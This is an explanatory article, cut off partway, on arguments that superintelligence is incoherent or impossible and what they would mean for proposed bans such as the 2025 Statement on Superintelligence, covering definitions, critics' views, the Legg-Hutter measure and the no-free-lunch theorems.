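# Claims that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, and what they would mean for a ban

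## What the proposed ban forbids, and three ways of saying there is nothing to forbid

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform all humans on virtually all cognitive tasks. Many of the leading AI companies have said they aim to build it, and since 2025 scientists, public figures and legislators have proposed to ban it. Some critics object to what would be lost under a ban, or doubt that governments could enforce one. Others say there is nothing to ban, because the word "superintelligence" has no clear meaning, or because nothing could ever be superintelligent, or because the sudden leap in machine ability that worries people cannot happen.

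### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, released it on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

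This makes it a conditional ban, which ends once its conditions are met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, went further and denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense". He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, in a comment that Hardin (2026) collected for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The text names no body to judge whether scientists agree, gives no figure for "strong" public support, and includes no penalties. On public support, the institute cited its own poll, in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

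Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, once an aide to Donald Trump, among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute first reported almost 65,000 signatures and later 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

In March 2023, the same institute circulated a letter asking laboratories to stop, for six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the request. Because the 2025 Statement sets its limit at a level of ability rather than at an existing product, it depends much more than the letter did on the meaning of one word, "superintelligence."

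Legislators in the United States and Britain have since taken up the idea in bills, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make the ban permanent.

### What the word means

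The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with one person at a time, even the cleverest, and covers every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". People have discussed the definition and the forecast together ever since, which is probably one reason why they mistake arguments against the explosion for arguments against the possibility of such a machine.

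The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now standard definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) repeats it, defining a superintelligence as any intellect far above human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, which Good's definition did not. In a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes at length, Bostrom called the definition tentative and left open how anyone might build such an intellect and whether it would have conscious experience. An argument that machines cannot be conscious therefore does not affect the definition. Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, far above humans in one field and useless outside it, but the proposed bans target the general kind.

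The Statement's description of superintelligence is close to Bostrom's. A paragraph of context above the call for a ban says that companies are trying to build AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release uses a looser definition, under which a superintelligence need only outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". This omits "significantly", and "most" could mean just over half. A system that narrowly beat the best humans at 60% of tasks and failed badly at the rest would therefore be a superintelligence under the press release's definition but not under the Statement's.

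In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a much higher threshold. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. To illustrate the scale, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better, perhaps ten times faster.

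The comparison is with experts using 2010 equipment because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on the latest tools would keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by first building one and then letting it do the work. Experts limited to 2010 equipment could not do this. Genewein and colleagues also considered a higher bar, at which adding a large group of humans to the system would no longer improve its results, but decided against it.

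They base their formal account on the Legg-Hutter score, which measures intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more. On that measure intelligence is a continuum, and an ASI is a long way up it, though they do not look for an exact threshold. The top of the continuum is a theoretical agent that no computer can fully implement. They place superintelligence below that limit and stress that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

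Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the benchmark. AGI and superintelligence are both broad, but AGI performs at a lower level. The boundary may be hard to see in practice, because AI models are already superhuman in many respects while still lacking breadth. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

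Writers often treat the terms as interchangeable, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) points out. SiliconANGLE did so on the day the Statement appeared. Its article *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) presented the Statement as a call to suspend AGI, which it described as AI that can perform many tasks better than humans. Existing systems arguably meet that description, so someone who knew the Statement only from this article would think its signatories wanted to stop work that was already well advanced.

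The definitions classify some systems differently. Suppose a system beats any single person at every cognitive task by a wide margin, but loses to a well-run research institute with a staff of thousands. Good would have called it ultraintelligent, but Genewein and colleagues would not call it an ASI. The Statement's wording covers it if "all humans" means each human, but not if it means humans working together. The first reading is more natural, but a company with a great deal of money at stake could argue for the second.

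Still, the definitions all compare a machine with people by how well they perform a very wide range of tasks. None requires the machine to arrive suddenly.

### Three claims that people run together

The incoherence claim is that "superintelligence" has no definite meaning, so nothing could count as one. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, made a mild form of this complaint in *machine learning futures 6* (2016), objecting that Bostrom defines superintelligence without defining intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had a related difficulty when they surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. They were unsure whether intelligence can be compared as "more" or "less" along a single dimension, so they asked about behaviour instead, specifically about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert still replied that they did not know what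 a typical human was.

People who make the impossibility claim accept that the word "superintelligence" has a meaning but deny that anyone can build one. They point to some limit in mathematics, physics or the nature of minds that would keep every machine near or below the human level.

The no-explosion claim is about how AI could reach superintelligence. In an intelligence explosion, AI would take over the research that produces better AI, and this loop would compress years of progress into months or less. People who make the no-explosion claim deny that the loop can speed up progress that much, but they may still expect superintelligence to come by ordinary steps.

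Calling something impossible is different from calling it meaningless. Physicists can rule out a perpetual-motion machine because they know what it would have to do. Likewise, nobody can prove superintelligence impossible without first saying what it is. The incoherence claim and the impossibility claim therefore exclude each other, and a critic who wants to make both has to offer them as alternatives: either the word means nothing, or it means something but nothing can fit it. Even if superintelligence is impossible, that does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Suppose a hard ceiling just above the best human minds prevents superintelligence. Automated research could still make ten years of progress in six months before stopping at that ceiling.

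An intelligence explosion could also happen without a definition of superintelligence, even if the concept is incoherent. Engineers can measure how much computing power a system needs to reach a fixed score on a fixed test. Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that better algorithms cut this requirement about threefold a year. If automated research raised the rate to threefold a month and kept it there, one year would bring twelve years' worth of such progress. Engineers could confirm this from the test results without deciding what "smarter than humans" means.

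Chess shows that a machine can pass the human level without an intelligence explosion. Programmers wrote the first chess programs in the 1950s, and a computer beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, after about four decades of better hardware and better search. No program designed its successor. "Better than any human at chess" also had a clear meaning before any machine fitted the description. Chess is a narrow game, so the example doesn't settle whether machines can pass humans in general ability, but it does show that "no superintelligence" doesn't follow from "no explosion". Genewein and colleagues describe four possible pathways from AGI to superintelligence: larger versions of existing methods, new kinds of method, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Refuting the explosion would bear mainly on the last.

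Researchers have long treated the two questions separately. Müller and Bostrom asked experts to suppose that machines had reached the level of a typical human in most professions, and then to estimate how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. These figures are too old to serve as a forecast, but they show that most of the experts surveyed doubted there would be a sudden jump and still expected machines to greatly surpass humans within decades.

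Someone who thinks superintelligence is merely far off makes none of the three claims, because that view assumes that the word means something and that the thing can exist. A government that plans a few years ahead can easily miss the difference between "not for a century" and "never". At a 2006 conference on AI, the organisers asked 123 participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 50 of them chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". The question was about human-level ability, but the same distinction applies to superintelligence. On the first group's view, a ban would eventually restrict someone. The timing also depends on how superintelligence is defined, since a machine that can outdo an entire research field is presumably further off than one that can beat any individual at most tasks.

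Each of the three claims would create a different problem for a law. If "superintelligence" means nothing, neither a laboratory nor a court can tell whether the laboratory is breaking the law. The Statement's condition for lifting the ban could not be met either, because scientists cannot agree that something is safe when they have no idea what would count as an example of it. If the word is clear but superintelligence is impossible, nobody can violate the ban. The problem then is whatever else the authorities restrict while enforcing it, and a conditional ban would have no natural end, because scientists could never correctly conclude that anyone will build superintelligence safely. If superintelligence is possible but can only come slowly, the ban has a real target. Legislators would have to decide how much gradual progress to allow, and they would have some time to observe that progress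 before setting the limit.

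## The view that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning

People who claim that superintelligence is incoherent usually start from the view that ordinary intelligence is a collection of many abilities with no single quantity behind them. On this view, a machine can be better than people at some things and worse at others, but nobody can say that it is smarter overall, let alone superintelligent.

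### Kelly: no ladder of minds

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published an essay called *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his website, The Technium. He called "smarter than humans" "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has more than one dimension. He was criticizing a kind of chart, used by Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, that shows intelligence as a line with small animals at one end and a genius at the other, the way a chart might show loudness in decibels. Anyone who accepts the line can easily imagine extending it past the genius.

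Kelly argued that if intelligence had one dimension, scientists could rank animals as different as octopuses, parrots, dolphins and gorillas from least to most intelligent. They have no evidence for such a ranking, only separate measures for different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but people are better at other kinds of thinking. Kelly applies the same reasoning to machines. A calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic, and he expects engineers to invent ways of thinking that no animal has, just as they built aircraft with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has. He expects the results to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

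The animals are good evidence against a complete ranking of minds, but weaker evidence that no two minds can be ranked. Most people would rank the gorilla above an earthworm on almost any test of thinking, even if they had no idea whether to rank it above the dolphin. "Smarter" may have a clear meaning for only some pairs of minds, so it matters whether a person and a superintelligence would be one of those pairs.

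### Pinker: as many intelligences as goals

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, reached much the same conclusion by a different route. He set it out in June 2022 in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson (2022) posted as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He found most accounts of AGI either mystical or circular. The mystical ones describe a power to solve any problem, and the circular ones define it as being smarter than humans in every way without explaining "smarter". He instead defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball tactic is intelligent can then depend on whether the player wants to win or throw the game, and on whether professional or college rules apply. Pinker inferred that there are as many intelligences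 as there are goals and environments, and he expected engineers to produce "better and better gadgets" but no superintelligence.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave an example: an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought anyone would call these AIs superintelligent. If he is right, the word has a meaning, and whether anyone can build such a system is an engineering question.

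Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", giving quantum physics and world politics as examples. He added that thinking a thousand times faster hardly helps in a search through exponentially many theories, and that it doesn't speed up experiments. Einstein's weakness in some subjects is a reason to add other geniuses to the example, as Aaronson had done. Aaronson answered the point about search by saying that the example already included Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. The point about experiments is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how fast science would move, not whether "superintelligence" has a meaning.

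A month later Pinker gave up the strict version of his claim. In a second exchange, which Aaronson posted as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he agreed that people could define superintelligence and would recognise it if they saw it. He still called it incoherent, but meant that it could not physically exist. He compared it with Superman's powers. Anyone can list flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, he said, but no single physiology produces all of them, and an athlete can't gain them by taking more steroids.

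Aaronson pointed out that Pinker had moved from claiming that superintelligence is incoherent to claiming that it is impossible. A perpetual-motion machine, for example, is presumably impossible, but the idea is coherent, unlike that of a square circle. Pinker protested that "recognise it if we saw it" is too subjective a standard for science, and that superintelligence is a product of unconstrained imagination. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have objected to the computer on the same grounds, by asking why anyone would expect one device to play music, order food and do difficult sums.

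Pinker has long defended the idea of *g*, a single statistical factor that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across different mental tests. In the same exchange, he responded to the writer Sarah Constantin's question of why one couldn't extend *g* past the human maximum. He compared *g* to the overall score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers tend to be better fencers, but you can't learn from the total how bodies work or how to build a super-athlete. In the 1970s, simple programs could already repeat strings of digits far better than any person, but they didn't help cure cancer.

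Pinker seems right about this. *g* summarises differences among humans, and a machine that scores high on an IQ test may lack the other abilities that high-scoring people usually have. Researchers can measure whether AI systems' abilities are correlated, but they can't infer this from human data.

### The choice of weights

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), gives the most careful version of the argument. They call AI "strange" because it is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and makes mistakes that few people would make. Their definition of intelligence is close to Pinker's. They accept that some systems can achieve a broader range of goals than others, but deny that anyone can reduce this to one number without making arbitrary choices.

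Someone trying to measure whether a system is smarter than humans would list the types of cognitive task, decide how much each type matters, test the system on all of them and combine the results. One scoring model might give the system 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, something very different. People could also dispute which tasks belong on the list. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes complex processing, but it is not obvious that it belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. The tester would have to either give it a weight or ignore a large part of human cognition.

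To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a person and two machines take three tests, each scored out of 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Jagged system | 90 | 85 | 40 | 71.7 | 49.5 |
| All-round system | 90 | 85 | 70 | 81.7 | 73.5 |

With equal weights, the jagged system scores well above the person, but it scores lower when the third task counts for 80% of the total. If the first two tasks share the remaining weight equally, the person moves ahead once the third task's weight passes about 58%. More testing of the person or the machine would not show whether the right weight is 50% or 65%. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, "Which is smarter?" has no answer for this pair until somebody chooses the weights.

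### Better at every task

The all-round system differs from the jagged one only in its third score. It beats the person by 30, 25 and 10 points, so its average is at least 10 points higher under any weights. It therefore dominates the person, meaning it is at least as good on every task and better on some.

An examiner can test for dominance without a common scale across tasks. If the first task were chess and the third were translation, the examiner could compare the person and the machine at each without deciding how many good translations are worth one win at chess.

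*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, presents the main reply to Kelly through an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the post's author because they are far better at every one of those skills. The author expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension of intelligence after another, rather than at a single moment.

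A reader objected in the comments that everyone knows the component skills of centre field, but nobody knows those of intelligence. The comparison can be between performance on tasks, though, rather than between mental faculties. A hospital can find out whether a doctor or a program reads scans more accurately without a theory of how either does it. Somebody still has to choose the tasks, and this choice causes problems later.

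The Statement on Superintelligence describes superintelligence only by how well a system performs cognitive tasks compared with humans, so it doesn't need to define intelligence first. Neil Lawrence's complaint that Bostrom defined superintelligence without defining intelligence is therefore a weak objection to the Statement.

Kelly and the two philosophers also describe the dominant machine clearly when they predict that nobody will see one. Kelly writes of future AI systems that "no one entity will do all we do better", because designers can't optimise every dimension at once. That prediction could turn out to be false, so it has a meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, yet they say that a superintelligence, unlike today's uneven systems, would have no significant intellectual deficits compared to humans. They think it much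 less likely than a machine that is far above people in some respects and below them in others, since people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine minds have different architectures. These are predictions about engineering, which can be tested against the AI systems that people build.

### People who use AI

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025) that intelligence is not well defined, especially as a comparison between species, and is the wrong thing to worry about anyway. They focus instead on capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.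 By the standards of people without technology, modern humans are already "superintelligent".

If tools are part of human ability, then AI is too. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. In a follow-up guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they describe superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". The two claims are consistent only if, as here, they apply to different definitions.

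But in their comparison, a person with access to the all-round system can copy its answers and so score at least the 90, 85 and 70 shown in the table. No machine, however capable, could do better than people who can use it and know when to defer to it. This follows from the rules of the comparison, so it isn't evidence about the machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess the human half of such a team can hardly do better than defer. It would be more informative to ask whether the people add anything. Genewein and colleagues decided against this higher bar, which makes sense even when people have every tool available. Their standard instead avoids the problem by limiting the human experts to 2010 technology.

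Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions that don't depend on how anyone defines the contest. They expect there to be relatively few real-world tasks in which AI outperforms people by as much as it does in chess. In particular, they predict it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think much of the remaining error in such tasks comes from chance, which no amount of thinking can remove.

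Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit of how well it can be done. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant trained teams with good data and simple software, not unaided brains. The two sides disagree about how much room for improvement remains, but both understand what it would mean for a machine to beat humans at forecasting.

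Replacing intelligence with capability also leaves the ban with a target, because outperforming people on cognitive tasks is a matter of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They dispute how much power those capabilities will bring and whether people can keep control. Their May 2026 argument against "extraordinary" government intervention in AI was about the drawbacks of such intervention and the alternatives to it, not the meaning of "superintelligence".

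### "Essentially all" and "significantly"

A machine that beat people at every cognitive task would clearly be smarter than they are, but there may never be such a machine. A man might predict what his sister will order for lunch better than any computer, because he knows things about her that nobody has recorded. If one such failure disqualified a machine, nothing would ever count as superintelligent. This is presumably why the Statement refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks and Bostrom to "virtually all" domains.

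These words raise the problem of weights again. Suppose a system beats everyone at 98 of 100 tasks, and a lawyer for its developer then divides each of the remaining two into 50 narrower ones. The system now wins at 98 of 198 tasks, slightly less than half, although it has not changed. Listing an ability as 50 tasks gives it 50 times the weight. A simple count also treats all failures alike, whether the system is bad at predicting lunch orders or at noticing its own mistakes.

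The disagreement shrinks as the machine's weaknesses become less serious. If the jagged system scored 59 on the third task instead of 40, that task would have to count for more than 96% of the total for the person to score higher overall. Hardly anyone would defend such a weighting. "Essentially all" is therefore vaguest for systems with a few serious weaknesses and fairly clear for systems with only trivial ones.

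A single absurd mistake doesn't show that a system is far less intelligent than humans, though someone who thinks of intelligence as a line may conclude that it does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers that fail on pictures anyone could label correctly. A system might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, for example. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent IQ test result doesn't show that a system has broad ability.

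"Significantly" raises a different difficulty, because dominance shows who is ahead but not by how much. To judge the margin, an examiner needs a scale for each task, though not a single scale for all tasks. Chess ratings are such a scale, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the points in their games. Novels and legal strategies have no comparable unit.

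People already do some tasks as well as possible. Careful players never lose at noughts and crosses, so no machine can significantly outperform them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasting elections is somewhat similar. On a strict reading, a machine that was overwhelmingly better than people wherever improvement was possible might still not meet the Statement's description, because it would only tie with them on many such tasks. A drafter could avoid this by excluding tasks at which humans are close to the best possible score, but the Statement's short description includes no such rule.

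The comparison with "all humans" is less of a problem. The table includes only one person, and a specialist who scored 95 on the first task would beat both machines at it. A test against all humans would use the best score anyone achieves on each task as the human row. That standard is much harder to meet but no less clear.

### Can one number measure intelligence after all?

Another reply to the critics is to build the single scale they say is missing. The best-known attempt is the Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts that they surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is very close to Pinker's definition.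 Because goals and environments vary, Pinker concluded that there are many intelligences. Legg and Hutter instead averaged over all the goals and environments.

The calculation starts with an agent, written π, in an environment, written μ. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A chess environment, for example, might give a reward only for winning. The total reward that the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1, is its value in that environment, V. The set E contains every environment that a computer program could generate. Each one gets a weight that depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The score is the sum of the agent's values, each multiplied by its weight:

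$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. The weights keep the infinite sum finite and favour agents that try simple explanations first. They also strongly affect the ranking. If these were the only two environments, an agent with a value of 0.6 in the simple one and 0 in the complex one would rank above an agent with values of 0.5 and 1. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for this bias towards simple environments, because almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe.

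The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in and gives more probability to those with shorter programs. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and it always takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI may do worse than another agent in a particular environment, but no agent has a better weighted average across all environments.

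No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Finding an environment's complexity requires finding the shortest program that generates it. Trying programs in order of length is not a reliable way to find it, because some run forever and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones will stop. A short program that is still running after a year might yet finish and turn out to be the right one. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) therefore lists incomputability as a major limitation of the measure.

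Programmers can write algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, though Genewein and colleagues warn that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. A quantity can be well defined even if nobody can calculate it, so the inability to calculate a system's Legg-Hutter score doesn't by itself support the incoherence claim, but it does mean that no regulator could look up the score.

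The more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language is a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant. This hardly matters for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence, however long the sequence is.

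In the Legg-Hutter score, though, the constant is in the exponent, so an interpreter of 50 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that a suitable choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one chosen environment. In the example of the three tasks, this would be like changing the weights from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to nearly 0, 0 and 1.

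An agent that acts may also never recover from a bad choice of machine. If the machine gives most of the weight to worlds in which any action except standing still ends all reward for ever, AIXI would stand still and never find out that it was safe to move. Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", so one of the measure's inventors shares the criticism.

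Legg and Hutter suggested choosing an especially simple reference machine, such as the one with the fewest internal states. But judging simplicity also requires a standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that if one required the chosen machine to be easy to imitate on another machine, one would then have to choose that other machine.

Dominance does not help if all computable environments count. Leike and Hutter also proved that every possible way of behaving is Pareto optimal across those environments, which means that nothing dominates it. Even for a foolish agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else, and there it beats every agent that behaves differently. A superintelligence can dominate people only on a restricted list of tasks, such as those that people care about.

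Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, mention the option of limiting the score to tasks "of current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees, but they don't intend their use of the score literally anyway. People would still disagree about whether to include tasks such as medicine or plumbing, but nobody could make the answer depend on one bizarre environment that no human will ever encounter.

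### What remains of the claim

The critics are right that no single correct number ranks all minds, and that some machines are neither smarter nor less smart than a person. This makes "superintelligence" vague, but vagueness is common and usually harmless. Some men are plainly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, a machine that beat the best human specialists by a wide margin at everything from surgery planning to diplomacy, and lost only at some trivial task, would plainly be superintelligent.

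The objection weakens some of the arguments for worrying about superintelligence more than it weakens the concept itself. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, criticizes Bostrom for using "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most of what human minds can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at planning. The proposed ban depends only on the ability to perform tasks. But Bostrom's mathematical account of an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a quantity that grows faster as it increases, and a collection of separate abilities provides no such quantity. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. That may be true, but anyone making this argument would then have to show that the abilities that speed up AI research will improve together.

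The vagueness would matter most to a ban if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about where AI is heading. A machine could become far better than any person at hacking, biology and persuasion while remaining bad at interpreting everyday scenes and at several other things people find easy. It might never outperform humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Its developer could then argue in good faith that the ban did not apply, even though the machine had most of the abilities that led people to propose a ban.

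## The view that no mind can be general, and the no-free-lunch theorems

Other critics object to general intelligence rather than to ranking minds. They argue that every mind, natural or artificial, is good at some kinds of problem only because it is bad at others, so nobody can build a machine that is good at everything. On this view, superintelligence is impossible if it means being good at everything. The best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked for many years at Meta. The argument draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results showing that a method that does well on some problems must do worse on others.

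### The two theorems

One theorem is about learning from examples, and the other is about searching for a good solution.

A learning program trains on cases with the correct answers, such as scans marked "tumour" or "no tumour", and then predicts the answers for new cases. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert counted only the mistakes on new cases, because a program could get the old ones right by memorising them. He proved that for any two learning methods, the first does better on, loosely speaking, "as many" possible sets of correct answers as the second does. If every possible set of answers counts equally, all learning methods make the same number of mistakes on average.

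A search program looks for the best of a finite number of options, such as the cheapest of many delivery routes. It tries one, sees what it costs, and uses the costs it has seen so far to choose the next. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, compared search methods after the same number of tries, ignoring repeats. Let f be a problem, meaning a complete list of the options and their costs. Let m be the number of tries and Φ the score, for example the lowest cost found so far. For any two methods A and B, the expected scores add up to the same total:

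$$\sum_{f}\mathbb{E}(\Phi\mid f,m,A)=\sum_{f}\mathbb{E}(\Phi\mid f,m,B)$$

The sum gives every possible problem the same weight. On that average, a program that looks for the highest point on a map by always walking downhill does as well as one that walks uphill or one that picks points at random.

### A case with three labels

Giving every possibility the same weight is a very strong assumption, even though it looks like a neutral way to express ignorance.

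A program sees that the first of three labels is 1 and has to guess the other two. Each is 0 or 1, so there are four possibilities. One program always guesses that the unseen labels match the first, and another always guesses that they are the opposite.

| The two unseen labels | Correct guesses, "same" | Correct guesses, "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
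| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average, equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Average, weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

If the four possibilities are weighted equally, each program gets one of the two unseen labels right on average. A cleverer rule wouldn't do better, because the label the program has seen contains no information about the others. Each unseen label is 1 in two of the possibilities and 0 in the other two, so any guess about it is right half the time.

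The same count works for larger cases. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. A learner is told that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. One of these functions is a cubic formula that turns 0 into 9, although most people would guess 0.

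Equal weights therefore mean assuming that the past has no bearing on the future. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter give the example of people who have seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years. With equal weights, a green sky tomorrow would still be as likely as a blue one.

The tie disappears once some possibilities are more likely than others. The last row of the table gives a weight of 0.7 to the regular possibility, in which all three labels match, and 0.1 to each of the others. The program that guesses "same" now averages 1.6 correct labels, and the other program averages 0.4.

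If the 0.7 weight went to the case where both unseen labels are 0, the two scores would swap. This illustrates a warning in Wolpert's retrospective, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), that showing the world isn't uniform does not by itself tell anyone which method to use. Wolpert used the uniform weighting as a mathematical tool and never meant it to describe the world. A method does well only if its assumptions fit the problems that come up. Machine-learning researchers call these assumptions the method's inductive bias, and a learner without any can only do as well as chance.

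### The argument that generality is a mistake

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues used the theorems in a wider argument against the idea of AGI, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They begin with humans, the supposed model of general intelligence, and argue that humans seem general only because they judge generality by the tasks that humans can do. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see, but not at chess.

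Goldfeder and colleagues reject a possible defense of human generality, that people can train for almost anything, including chess. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. He represents the best that human training can do, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. People also can't learn to navigate by echo at a high level, as some animals do.

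Goldfeder and colleagues next argue that true generality is infeasible. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, then restate the idea in terms of energy. A system that spends a fixed amount of energy on learning a few tasks should do better at them than a system that spreads the same amount over many. If a system spreads the energy over infinitely many tasks, each gets almost none.

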